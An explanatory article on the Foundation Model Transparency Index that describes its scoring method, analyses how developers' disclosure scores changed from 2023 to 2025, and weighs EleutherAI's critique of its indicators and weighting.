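# The Foundation Model Transparency Index: how it scores AI developers on disclosure, and what the scores show

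## What is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and how does a developer earn points?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a public scorecard of companies that build large AI models. Researchers led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) give each company a score out of 100 for disclosing what went into its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. They have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

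A foundation model, such as GPT-4, Gemini or Llama, is a large AI model that a company trains on a wide range of data and others can adapt to many uses. Training one takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, but adapting one may only require typing instructions in plain language. As a result, a handful of companies, called developers, build the models that thousands of other companies and many millions of people rely on.

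The group behind the index came from Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The lead author of the latest edition, Alexander Wan, is at UC Berkeley. A five-member advisory board, which includes the economist Daron Acemoglu, comments on the design. CRFM and the Stanford institute that houses it have partnerships with companies that the team scores, including Google and IBM. Wan, Klyman and colleagues declare these ties in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and state that the ties did not affect the results.

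In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) started from the history of social media, where companies disclosed little about how they moderated content or shared user data, and serious harm followed. They saw the same pattern emerging in AI. OpenAI, for instance, had declined to reveal GPT-4's size, hardware or training method. Many people were calling for more openness, but nobody had measured which developers were open about what. The team used a composite index, a social science method whose best-known example is the United Nations' Human Development Index for countries. The method breaks a vague concept into many small questions that a researcher can settle, then adds up the answers. Researchers can also repeat the measurement over time. Bommasani and colleagues concede that any such index can be reductive, and that choosing and weighting its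 questions is partly subjective.

### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The team sorts its 100 criteria, called indicators, into three domains. In the 2025 edition, 34 upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model. They include the five largest sources of licensed training data, the energy used in the final training run, and the cost of building the model. Another 30 indicators cover the model itself, such as the risks the developer considered and how far the training data overlap with the tests the developer uses to measure the model's abilities. The remaining 36 are downstream indicators, such as the five largest government contracts for the model and statistics on how often the developer enforces its usage rules. Each domain groups related indicators into subdomains, such as compute (computing power) or usage data.

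Each indicator is worth one point. If $x_i$ is 1 when a developer's disclosure meets the standard for indicator $i$, and 0 when it falls short, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i .$$

Every indicator carries the same weight, so publishing terms of use counts as much as revealing what the model cost, and a domain's share of the total depends only on how many indicators it contains. Developers can't earn half points. To earn the point for basic model properties, a developer has to disclose all five of the model's input formats, output formats, size, components and architecture, and gets nothing for disclosing only four. Where the standard calls for a figure, one significant digit is usually enough.

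Developers earn points for disclosing their practices, whether or not those practices are good. For example, one indicator covers data workers, the people paid to write or label training data. The scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* require a developer to state what these workers earn, in which countries most of them live and what protections they have, but set no minimum wage. The team's sample answer describes an imaginary contractor that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month, and a real developer could earn the point with the same answer. Similarly, a developer can earn the point on researcher credits by disclosing that it gives outside researchers no free credits to use its model.

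A few indicators do depend on what the developer does. A developer earns the point for open weights only if it lets anyone download the model's trained parameters for free, so disclosing that the weights are secret doesn't earn the point. A developer must also measure the overlap between training data and tests before it can disclose that overlap.

### From flagship model to final score

For the 2025 edition, the team drafted the indicators between January and March, then showed them to the advisory board and outside reviewers. In late April, it began writing to 23 companies.

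The index scores each developer on one flagship model. Developers that take part choose the model in consultation with the index team, based on the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society. The 2025 index uses choices made in May of that year, so it scores Google on Gemini 2.5, OpenAI on o3 and Meta on Llama 4.

The next step is the transparency report, which covers each of the 100 indicators in turn. Who writes it has changed with every edition. In 2023 the Index team did all the work, searching the web by a fixed protocol and scoring ten developers on what was already public. In 2024 it asked 19 developers to write the reports themselves, and 14 did. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explained in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that they switched because a search can miss things, public statements often relate only indirectly to an indicator,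 and searching is expensive. They wondered, too, whether information is transparent in any useful sense if a systematic search can't find it. Under the new method, developers could also earn points for information they first made public in the report.

The 2025 edition mixed the two methods because only seven of the 23 companies agreed to write a report: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta (Stanford CRFM, 2025). They had four weeks, and could request up to two more. The team prepared reports on six others that it thought too significant to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these it searched company websites, code repositories, research papers, regulatory filings and model cards, the summary sheets that developers publish alongside a model. It excluded journalists' reports and accepted only what the companies had published themselves.

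The team also used an AI agent, a language model that could search the web and read PDF files, to look for information on the same six developers. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, one of the six models being assessed. It could make up to ten searches per indicator, all within the developer's own pages. Team members then compared the agent's findings with their own. For each developer, the agent missed information that people had found on an average of 8 indicators (range 4 to 16), and it found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 (range 8 to 17).

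Nearly all of the agent's advantage came from the downstream domain, where it found information people had missed on 8.7 indicators per developer and missed information they had found on 2.7. It did worse than people upstream, where the figures were 0.5 and 2.8. Wan and colleagues think this is because facts about training tend to lie deep inside a few long technical documents, while facts about policies and products are scattered across many web pages, which an agent can keep searching without tiring. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, whereas people's errors were mostly omissions, so experts had to check everything it found. The counts are a rough guide to what agents could do at the time, because the team that had done the human search also judged which side had found more, and the agent ran on a model from the first half of 2025. The team made all the judgements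 behind the published scores itself, without using the agent's.

Once the reports were complete, two team members independently scored each of the 13 developers on all 100 indicators. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people awarding points at random, each at the final average rate of 41 in 100, would agree about 52% of the time ($0.41^2 + 0.59^2$). The much higher actual rate suggests that the standards are clear enough for two trained readers to apply similarly. But both scorers belong to the team that wrote the standards, so a misreading they share would not show up as disagreement. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues raised the possibility of using outside scorers in later editions, but the 2025 edition still relied on team members.

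The team then sent all 13 developers their scored reports, including the six developers that had not written their own. Developers had a week to give a first reply, and many then emailed and met with the team to correct misreadings or supply more information. These exchanges raised the average score. The team then finalized the scores and sent the reports back for a last check before publication. Developers have been able to contest their scores since the first edition, when all ten replied and eight disputed particular points.

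### Why the team rewrote the indicators in 2025

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. The 2025 edition also has 100, but only 9 of them are unchanged. The team derived 36 from older indicators by modifying, splitting or merging them, and wrote the other 55 from scratch, so most of the available points are now for different disclosures.

One reason was that developers had been earning points for statements of little use to anyone. Wan and colleagues explain that the old indicator on capabilities accepted "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", and a description as broad as "text generation" could count towards it. The new indicator requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised during post-training, the stage after the initial bulk training when a developer shapes the model's behaviour and skills. This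 list shows what the developer was trying to build, which outsiders cannot work out by using the model.

Earlier editions also had no clear standard for when outsiders could reproduce a developer's tests. The team now requires the developer to release the code and prompts. Other additions reflect changes in the industry since 2023, such as synthetic training data (text or images that another model generates) and the protocols through which AI agents communicate with other software. Others concern the company more than its technology: its organisation chart, its plans for future models, and whether any internal or external body reviews a model before release.

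Some changes made points easier to earn. Developers had disclosed nothing on several topics, and after talking to them the team narrowed its requirements. A developer now has to name only its five largest data sources instead of all of them, and the team was lenient about how developers ranked them.

### A worked example: DeepSeek's computing power

The compute subdomain has nine indicators, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek earned four of the nine points in 2025. The evidence came from the technical papers on its flagship model, DeepSeek-R1, and on DeepSeek-V3, the earlier model that R1 was built on.

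| Indicator | What the scorers found | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the final training run | Hours of chip use, but no count of operations | 0 |
| Computing power including experiments | Nothing | 0 |
| Duration of training | About 67 days and 2.8 million chip-hours | 1 |
| Hardware | 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for V3 and 512 for R1 | 1 |
| Provider | DeepSeek's own cluster | 1 |
| Energy use | Nothing | 0 |
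| Carbon emissions | Nothing | 0 |
| Water use | Nothing | 0 |
| Internal allocation | Chip-hours for each stage of training | 1 |

The scorers calculated the 67 days, which DeepSeek had not published as a single figure. DeepSeek had reported that each trillion tokens (word fragments) of V3's initial training took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days, and that this phase took 2.664 million chip-hours in all. The scorers calculated that the phase lasted about 55 days (2,664 ÷ 180 × 3.7) and added 12 days for R1.

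The scorers were stricter on the first indicator, which requires a count of the arithmetic operations in the training run and an account of how the developer measured it. They noted in Stanford CRFM's report that one could estimate the count from the published chip-hours only by assuming a conversion factor, and they gave no point. They seem willing to calculate from a developer's numbers, but not to supply missing assumptions. They were more generous on internal allocation, where they accepted DeepSeek's breakdown by stage of training although the standard calls for a breakdown by team, such as safety or infrastructure.

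A developer can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information itself. Many developers rent computing power from a cloud company, which may be the only party that knows how much electricity or water a training run used. Since 2025, a developer in that position earns the point if it explains what information it lacks and why, and names the party that holds it. DeepSeek would have had difficulty earning the points for energy, carbon and water this way, because it trained its models on its own machines. The team also generally awards a point when a contract forbids disclosure and the developer is clear about the restriction. For instance, a developer that buys articles from a news publisher can earn the point on what it pays by stating that its contract keeps the terms secret.

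## How have the scores changed, and how much of the change is real?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The index team announced the latest result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford HAI, the institute that houses CRFM. Most of the 17-point fall came from a change in which developers the team scored. A dash means a developer received no score that year.

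| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Hugging Face and partners | 53 | 85 | – |
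| Aleph Alpha | – | 75 | – |
| Microsoft | – | 62 | – |
| Stability AI | 47 | 58 | – |
| Cohere | 34 | – | – |
| Adept | – | 33 | – |
| Inflection | 21 | – | – |
| **Total** | 370 | 811 | 529 |
| **Developers scored** | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| **Average** | 37.0 | 57.93 | 40.69 |

Wan and colleagues give the 2025 average as 40 in their abstract, while Bommasani and colleagues round it to 41 on the project's website. One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but the published average of 40.69 requires a total of 529, which the scores reach only if Anthropic has 46 and Meta has 31.

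Wan and colleagues anticipated a 2026 edition in their 2025 paper, but none had appeared by early December 2026. They published the 2025 paper in a journal in 2026, so a 2026 citation of it refers to the 2025 scores.

### Who the team scored

Nine developers have scores for both 2024 and 2025. In alphabetical order, from AI21 Labs to Writer, their averages were

$$\frac{75+41+51+47+64+60+55+49+56}{9}=\frac{498}{9}=55.3$$

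in 2024 and

$$\frac{66+39+46+41+95+31+18+35+72}{9}=\frac{443}{9}=49.2$$

in 2025. These returning developers therefore fell by about 6 points, roughly a third of the headline fall. The other 11 points came from turnover. Five developers dropped out after 2024, including the top scorer, and they had averaged 62.6. The four that replaced them (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

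The same arithmetic for the 2024 rise gives a very different result:

| Source of the change in the average | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers dropped out | +2.4 | −2.6 |
| Returning developers' scores changed | +18.9 | −6.1 |
| New developers joined | −0.3 | −8.5 |
| **Total change** | **+20.9** | **−17.2** |

(The first column is off by 0.1 because of rounding.) Changes in which developers were scored explain very little of the rise but most of the fall. The average of 41 still fairly describes the 13 developers in 2025, and it matters that newly prominent companies such as DeepSeek and xAI disclose so little. But their arrival in the index isn't evidence that any developer became less open.

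Six developers have scores in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average rose from 35.8 (215 ÷ 6) in 2023 to 53.8 (323 ÷ 6) in 2024, then fell to 43.0 (258 ÷ 6) in 2025, a net gain of about 7 points. That gain came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which rose 41 and 27 points over the two years, while the other four fell by about 6 points on average. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second of the six in 2023, but last and second-to-last in 2025.

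### The rise in 2024

The first two editions used the same indicators, so new questions can't explain the rise in scores. The main change was that developers took over writing the reports in 2024 and could use them to disclose information that they hadn't made public before.

In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues counted 233 pieces of newly disclosed information, an average of 16.6 per developer. These added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been just under 44. Writer, for example, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. This part of the rise was real, because the public learned something it hadn't known.

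The scores of AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI are the most directly comparable, because the team scored each company on the same model in both editions. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta gained 6 and OpenAI gained 1. About half of AI21 Labs' 75 points in the second edition came from new information, so the other dozen or so points it gained came from information that was already public by 2024. That information was either published between the two editions or missed in the team's first search. OpenAI's single point came from a clarification about detecting text written by GPT-4.

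The five other returning developers had new flagship models, and one of them, Hugging Face, also had new partners. Its 2023 score was for BLOOMZ, developed with the BigScience project, and its 2024 score was for StarCoder, developed with the BigCode project and the software company ServiceNow. Its 32-point gain is therefore the difference between two projects' scores. Leaving it out barely changes the average gain, which is still 17 points for the other seven developers.

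Some of the new points reflect less openness than they might suggest. The average score on the data labour indicators rose from 17% to 50%, partly because three developers stated that they used no outside data workers. The other 11 developers averaged 36%, and only Stability AI disclosed what it paid outside workers.

### The fall in 2025

The 6-point fall among returning developers is harder to interpret because the indicators, the flagship models and some of the reports' authors all changed at once.

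The rewritten indicators had a clear effect on the capabilities subdomain, where the average score dropped from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Twelve of the 13 developers still published test results, but the subdomain now has only four indicators. No developer earned the point for disclosing the overlap between training and test data, and only AI21 Labs and IBM earned the one for releasing test code and prompts. Turnover among developers doesn't explain the drop, since the nine returning developers averaged only 44%.

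All nine also had new flagship models. In 2024 Mistral was scored on Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, and in 2025 on Medium 3, which it kept closed. It lost all 15 of its upstream points and 37 points overall. AI21 Labs and IBM switched from closed flagships to open-weight ones. A developer's score can therefore change a great deal even if it withdraws no documents about its old model.

The third change was who wrote the reports. In 2025 the seven developers that wrote their own averaged 54 points (379 ÷ 7), while the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25 (150 ÷ 6). Developers can reveal information that the team could not find by searching, such as how their staff are organised. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only developers that wrote their own reports earned the point. The same was true of 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream indicators.

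But authorship can't explain the whole gap, because developers choose whether to take part, and the more secretive ones may be more likely to decline. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that cover inherently public things, such as downloadable weights or terms of use, where a developer gains no advantage by writing its own report. Developers that wrote reports still earned 4.6 of the six points on average, against 3.5 for the others, a gap of about 18 percentage points compared with 29 for the whole index. Six indicators are too few to measure precisely how much of the gap is real, but the result suggests that a good part of it reflects real differences between the companies. Anthropic, whose report the team wrote, also outscored four developers that wrote their own.

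One way to remove the effect of authorship is to look only at the seven developers that wrote their own reports in both years. Their average score fell by 2 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. The drop was that small only because IBM gained 31 points; the average for the other six fell from 54.7 to 47.3. With so few developers, the direction of each score is more informative than the average, and five of the seven scores fell. Among all nine returning developers, seven scored lower. Meta and Mistral lost 66 points between them, while AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost fewer than 10.

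Small losses like these are weak evidence that a developer became less open. In 2025, the average score rose by 9.7 points during the weeks when developers could respond to their initial scores, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The effort a developer puts into answering the team's questions can therefore change its score by more than the whole 6-point fall. Meta and OpenAI probably did become less open, since their losses were large and they wrote their own reports both times. Amazon lost 2 points, which is too few to tell whether it became less open.

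### Information that developers stopped disclosing

Comparing what a developer disclosed on the same subject in both years gives better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. For GPT-4, it also described enforcing its usage rules with automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. The equivalent document for o3 mentions little beyond the model's ability to refuse image-generation requests that may break the rules.

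AI21 Labs had the third-highest score in 2025, even though it withheld several training figures that it had disclosed for its 2024 flagship. It had reported training the 2024 model on 1.2 trillion tokens, using between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, but gave neither figure for its 2025 flagship. It also stopped disclosing the number of operations in the training run and the resulting carbon emissions, and referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes instead.

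Meta's case is more mixed. In 2024 it disclosed that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it reported 7.38 million chip-hours on H100s, but not the number of chips. Outsiders can still estimate the total computing power from the chip-hours. In other areas Meta clearly disclosed less. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and it no longer disclosed which behaviours it permitted or prohibited in the model, or the stages and objectives of its training.

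These examples show that some developers did withdraw information, whatever happened to the average. Wan and colleagues selected them as illustrations, so they don't show how common this was. Some developers also disclosed more. IBM gained points in all three domains, and Writer gained 16 points, 11 of them from downstream disclosures. They were the only developers in the 2025 edition to disclose what their models cost to build, which was about $10 million for IBM and $7–8 million for Writer.

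### What stays hidden

The averages for the larger subdomains in 2025 varied widely:

| Subdomain | What it covers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | Size and content of the training data | 15% |
| Usage data | How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Compute | Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Impact | Products, customers and users | 29% |
| Data acquisition | Where the training data came from | 31% |
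| Risks | Dangers considered and tested | 32% |
| Model mitigations | Safeguards trained into the model | 37% |
| Model information | Size, architecture and parent models | 38% |
| Capabilities | Skills trained and tested | 40% |
| Model access | Who can use or download the model, and how | 40% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Incidents, reported flaws and feedback | 43% |
| Model behaviour policy | What the model should and shouldn't do | 67% |
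| Acceptable use policy | What users may and may not do | 69% |
| Release | Updates, terms and distribution | 69% |
| Downstream mitigations | Safeguards for products that use the model | 75% |

Developers disclose most about rules and product documentation, and least about what goes into a model and what happens after its release. This pattern is more trustworthy than changes in the average score because it also appeared under the old indicators. In 2024, developers scored an average of 7% on access to training data and 15% on impact, the two lowest averages of all 23 subdomains.

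One or two companies raised some of the 2025 averages considerably. IBM and Writer earned every point in the compute subdomain, and without them its average would be 12%. Only they disclosed how much computing power their final training run used. Wan and colleagues add that developers were most secretive about the models that used the most computing power, according to outside estimates. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), Ritchie was still urging AI companies to publish this figure for each of their models.

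Only IBM named its largest sources of licensed training data, and eight developers scored zero in the data properties subdomain. Ten developers disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. Apart from IBM, Meta was the only large American technology company to give any environmental figure. It estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or zero after counting its purchases of clean energy.

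No developer published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic went further than most by publishing an analysis of a million Claude conversations, which shows what people use the model for but not how much they use it in total.

In 2025, no developer disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. Twelve published capability results, but outsiders can't tell how far a high score reflects memory of the test questions rather than ability. Only four developers (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. All of them except AI21 Labs also published tests of whether their safeguards worked.

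### Why open weights don't guarantee a high score

Developers with open-weight flagship models have averaged higher than those with closed ones in every edition. Their lead was 20 points in 2023 (51 against 31), less than 2 in 2024 (59 against 57) and 15 in 2025 (50 against 35). But the 2025 median was lower for open-weight developers (32) than for closed ones (37). High scores from IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open-weight average, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, average only 30. Writer, a developer with a closed flagship, came second overall.

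Releasing a model's weights directly satisfies only one of the 100 indicators. Anyone who downloads a model can inspect its size and structure, and all five open-weight developers scored at least 75% on model information. The weights don't show which licensed data the developer bought, how much electricity it used or what it paid its data workers. They also don't show how people use the model, and the developer may not know this either once others run copies on their own machines. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored zero on usage data, impact and post-deployment monitoring.

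Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the same limits. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, requires for AI. But fuller disclosure is possible. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

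## Does a high score mean that a developer is transparent?

A high score means a developer gave acceptable answers to many of the team's questions. Critics have argued since the first edition that many of those questions are the wrong ones. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, published a long critique on its blog in October 2023, about a week after the index appeared.

Its four authors, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, disclosed that each of them had worked on BLOOMZ, the model behind Hugging Face's 2023 score, or belonged to an institution that had. The index team had similar ties. In *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the journal version of the first paper, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) declare that two of them had contributed to BLOOM, the model BLOOMZ was made from.

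In their original post, which Lambert (2023) also ran in a newsletter as *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, the critics overlooked a point that the team awarded for releasing a model's weights. They also argued that BLOOMZ deserved 87 points. They later updated the post to acknowledge the missed point and lower the figure to 85.

### A measure of models or of companies?

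The critics mainly object that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Researchers build a model once, describe it in a paper and release it under a licence, whereas a company keeps running a hosted service and can change its terms. Many of the 2023 indicators make sense only for a service, such as whether users can appeal when the company penalises them for breaking its rules. EleutherAI counted more than ten that could not apply to BLOOMZ, or to any research model released under a permissive licence. For example, Hugging Face could not know how many people BLOOMZ affected, and the critics thought that secretly monitoring users to find out would be a serious breach of trust.

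Bommasani and colleagues defend the downstream questions by arguing that AI affects society most directly through its use. They add that an open developer can be fully transparent by stating how much it monitors that use. They also told the critics that a developer would earn points for disclosing that it doesn't store or sell user data. The critics found this unreasonable. By their count, BLOOMZ had lost seven points on user data because its makers hadn't thought to rule out practices that nobody suspected them of.

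The critics are right about research projects, but their argument is much weaker for a company with millions of users, which might sell those users' data. Later editions have moved towards companies. Wan and colleagues describe the index as a measure of AI companies, and they exclude non-profit and academic developers, whose practices they say "naturally differ" from those of businesses. This avoids the mismatch, but it also excludes some of the most open projects, including the Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

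The team has also dropped or changed several indicators that the critics objected to. The 2025 edition drops the indicator on government inquiries, which gave a zero to any developer that had received none but didn't say so. It also drops the separate indicators for trustworthiness tests that the critics considered ill-defined. Developers that rent computing power can now earn the energy point by naming the company that holds the figures, which addresses a complaint about smaller developers. But the team kept an indicator on detecting machine-generated content, although the critics had warned that it would encourage companies to oversell detectors that don't work on text. The team thanked Lambert and two other outside reviewers for commenting on the new indicators.

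### Did BLOOMZ deserve 53 points or 85?

The index team gave Hugging Face 53 points for BLOOMZ, 32 fewer than the critics gave it. Some of the gap comes from the questions that the critics considered inapplicable. They also argued that the team was wrong to withhold at least seven points for missing usage rules, because the model's licence set out what users could and couldn't do.

Other disagreements were about facts. The team gave BLOOMZ no point for disclosing who owned the computing hardware, but the critics said that the BLOOMZ paper named the owner and that the documentation linked to the paper. The team also marked the training data as undisclosed, although the critics said that the model card linked to a detailed description. The team required a developer's documentation to contain the information or explicitly point to it. If the critics are right about the links, BLOOMZ met this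 requirement and the team made mistakes.

Hugging Face was one of the eight developers that contested their scores before publication. According to Bommasani and colleagues, these developers disputed an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points, so the researchers mostly kept their original scores.

The two sides also disagreed about whether BLOOMZ was the right model to score. The critics considered BLOOM the project's flagship and noted that only 4 of the BLOOMZ paper's 19 authors came from Hugging Face. The Index team wanted an established company it could follow over time, and treated the collaboration's model as Hugging Face's.

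In the 2024 edition, Hugging Face and its new partners scored 85 for StarCoder on the same 100 indicators, this time based on a report they had written themselves. StarCoder is a different model, so this is only indirect evidence of what BLOOMZ deserved. But it shows that an open collaboration could earn most of the points, which weakens the claim that the questions keep such projects from scoring well. It also makes it more plausible that the Index team's web search missed a good deal in 2023.

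### What releasing weights and data is worth

Machine learning researchers generally call a project transparent if it releases its model, data and evaluation methods, because others can then check its claims. The 2023 edition gave 3 points out of 100 for releasing the weights and training data, one for full access to the model and two for access to the data. The index's team argued that releasing weights also helped a developer earn five other points, such as those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. EleutherAI found that GPT-4 had earned all five even though OpenAI had not released its weights.

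GPT-4 scored a total of 48, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. It even earned half the points for training methods and basic model facts. The critics thought an index designed for researchers would have given it zero, and they calculated that a project focused on releasing its model, data and evaluation methods could score as low as 30. Zero seems too harsh for an index that also covers usage rules and safety testing, which matter to customers and regulators. But a reader who saw only the total could easily conclude that OpenAI was about half open about GPT-4.

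The stricter 2025 indicators reveal this kind of secrecy more clearly. OpenAI scored zero on data properties, compute and model information for o3. It still scored 35 overall, and at least 32 of those points were outside the upstream domain. Releasing weights still earns one point directly, and giving outsiders access to the training data earns another. One point for data access seems low, because anyone who has the data can measure its size, identify its languages and check how much it overlaps with published tests.

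### Does the ranking depend on the weights?

Wan and colleagues publish a percentage for each developer in 15 of the larger subdomains, so anyone can test how much the weighting affects the ranking. Giving all 15 equal weight barely changes the order. Amazon moves just ahead of Google, Meta moves ahead of DeepSeek, and xAI and Midjourney are no longer tied.

Averaging only the four subdomains closest to the critics' concerns changes the middle of the ranking completely. DeepSeek's average, for example, is

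$$\frac{17+20+44+75}{4}=39,$$

compared with (25 + 0 + 0 + 25) ÷ 4 = 12.5 for Anthropic. The table gives the same calculation for the seven developers in the middle of the 2025 ranking. For comparison, it also gives their average across six downstream subdomains: usage data, impact, post-deployment monitoring, model behaviour policy, acceptable use policy and downstream mitigations.

| Developer | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Model information | Average of these four | Average of six downstream | Official score |
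|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 13% | 74% | 46 |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 55% | 41 |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 7% | 55% | 39 |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 57% | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% | 39% | 23% | 32 |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% | 38% | 40% | 31 |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% | 31% | 25% | 26 |

All four closed developers have higher official scores than the three open-weight ones, but the open-weight developers all rank higher on the four subdomains about how a model was made. This is partly because anyone who downloads a model can see much of what the model information subdomain covers. Without that subdomain, DeepSeek (27%), Meta (25%) and Alibaba (16%) still rank highest, but Alibaba is barely ahead of Google (15%).

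The top of the ranking is more stable. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are the top three on the official score, on the equal average of all 15 subdomains and on the average of the four. On the downstream average, Anthropic narrowly passes AI21 Labs for third place. DeepSeek ranks fourth of the 13 developers on disclosure about how its model was made, but last on the downstream average, behind even xAI and Midjourney.

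The critics' objection therefore holds for the middle of the ranking, where the order depends on which kind of disclosure a reader cares about. The calculation can't show that the team chose the wrong weights, because the four subdomains reflect the critics' priorities. A scientist studying how companies build models has good reason to rank DeepSeek above Anthropic, while a hospital choosing a chatbot has good reason to rank Anthropic higher. The subdomain scores are more useful to both of them than the total.

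### Writing for the checklist

The critics also expected companies to treat the score as a target. They cited Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and called the index mostly a "pay-to-win game". They argued that a rich company could hire people to write something about every item without changing what it does, while small developers and independent researchers couldn't afford to. Bommasani and colleagues cite the same law and concede that companies with larger legal teams or more documentation staff are likely to score better, and that a developer could gain easy points by adding minor details.

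So far, companies with more money haven't scored much higher. In 2025 the six established companies averaged 41.0 points and the seven startups 40.4, and the median was 35 for both groups. (Wan and colleagues give averages of 46.4 and 35.6, but the published scores don't produce those figures for the groups they list.) Writer and AI21 Labs, both startups, scored far higher than Google, Amazon and Meta, which could easily have paid staff to prepare the reports. The work of writing a report may still keep some developers out, since one company declined to take part in 2025 because its team was too busy.

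Several large companies often explained why they wouldn't answer. Amazon said it did not publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google did so for 30. Anthropic repeated the same sentence about proprietary information for 27. In 2023, the team awarded points to developers that explicitly said they didn't share information on a topic, so developers could have gamed the index by refusing to disclose. The 2025 scoring appears stricter. Google explained at some length that publishing its computing power could help competitors and attackers, but it received no point for that indicator.

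In 2025 the team gave developers a template that included, for the first time, an example answer for each indicator. Wan and colleagues found that almost every IBM answer followed the format of the example. IBM's score of 95 could therefore partly reflect skill at filling in forms, but following the format isn't necessarily gaming. The template is supposed to show companies exactly what to disclose, and matching formats make their answers easier to compare.

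IBM's answers mostly support the second reading. IBM broke down the $10 million cost of its model into $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for searching for good training settings, the final pre-training run and post-training. It was the only developer to release code for training and running its model, and it earned six points that no other developer did. It couldn't have got any of that from the template. The six other companies that wrote reports had the same examples, and they scored between 31 and 72.

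Still, a well-formatted answer can be less informative than it looks. The risk-test results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0, an earlier version of the flagship, Granite 3.3. IBM also had less to lose by disclosing information than the developers of the most expensive models, some of which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Its score is good evidence that it was open about Granite, but weak evidence of how open it would be about a model that expensive.

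### What a point can't show

The team would still rely largely on what developers say, even with better questions and different weights. The scorers can decide whether a statement meets the standard, but they can't inspect a developer's payroll, contracts or electricity meters. Nobody outside Writer, for instance, can confirm that its model cost $7–8 million.

Outsiders can sometimes check one figure against another. In 2024, Writer disclosed that it ran 1,024 chips for 74 days, or about 1.8 million chip-hours, and used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. That is about 446 watts per chip, which is plausible for a chip that draws up to 400 watts, once the rest of the server and the cooling are included. But a company could also invent consistent figures.

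To check a developer's disclosures properly, other people need material from the developer that they can use. Three of the 2025 indicators call for the code and prompts needed to repeat a developer's tests of its model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. The 13 developers together earned three of the 39 possible points on these indicators. IBM earned two and AI21 Labs earned one.

A developer can also earn a point without providing the information that the indicator's name suggests. Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four, although both disclosed that they lacked information from the businesses that deploy their models about how much people use the models and for what. Admitting this is honest and useful, but Writer's full score doesn't mean that the public knows how people use its model.

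A point also doesn't mean that the developer behaves well. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a company that disclosed paying data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that paid $20 an hour and didn't disclose it would not. They warn that companies could use a good score to appear responsible and to argue against stricter regulation. The critics also argue that documents describing a model's possible harms don't make its developer more transparent, just as a gun company doesn't become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

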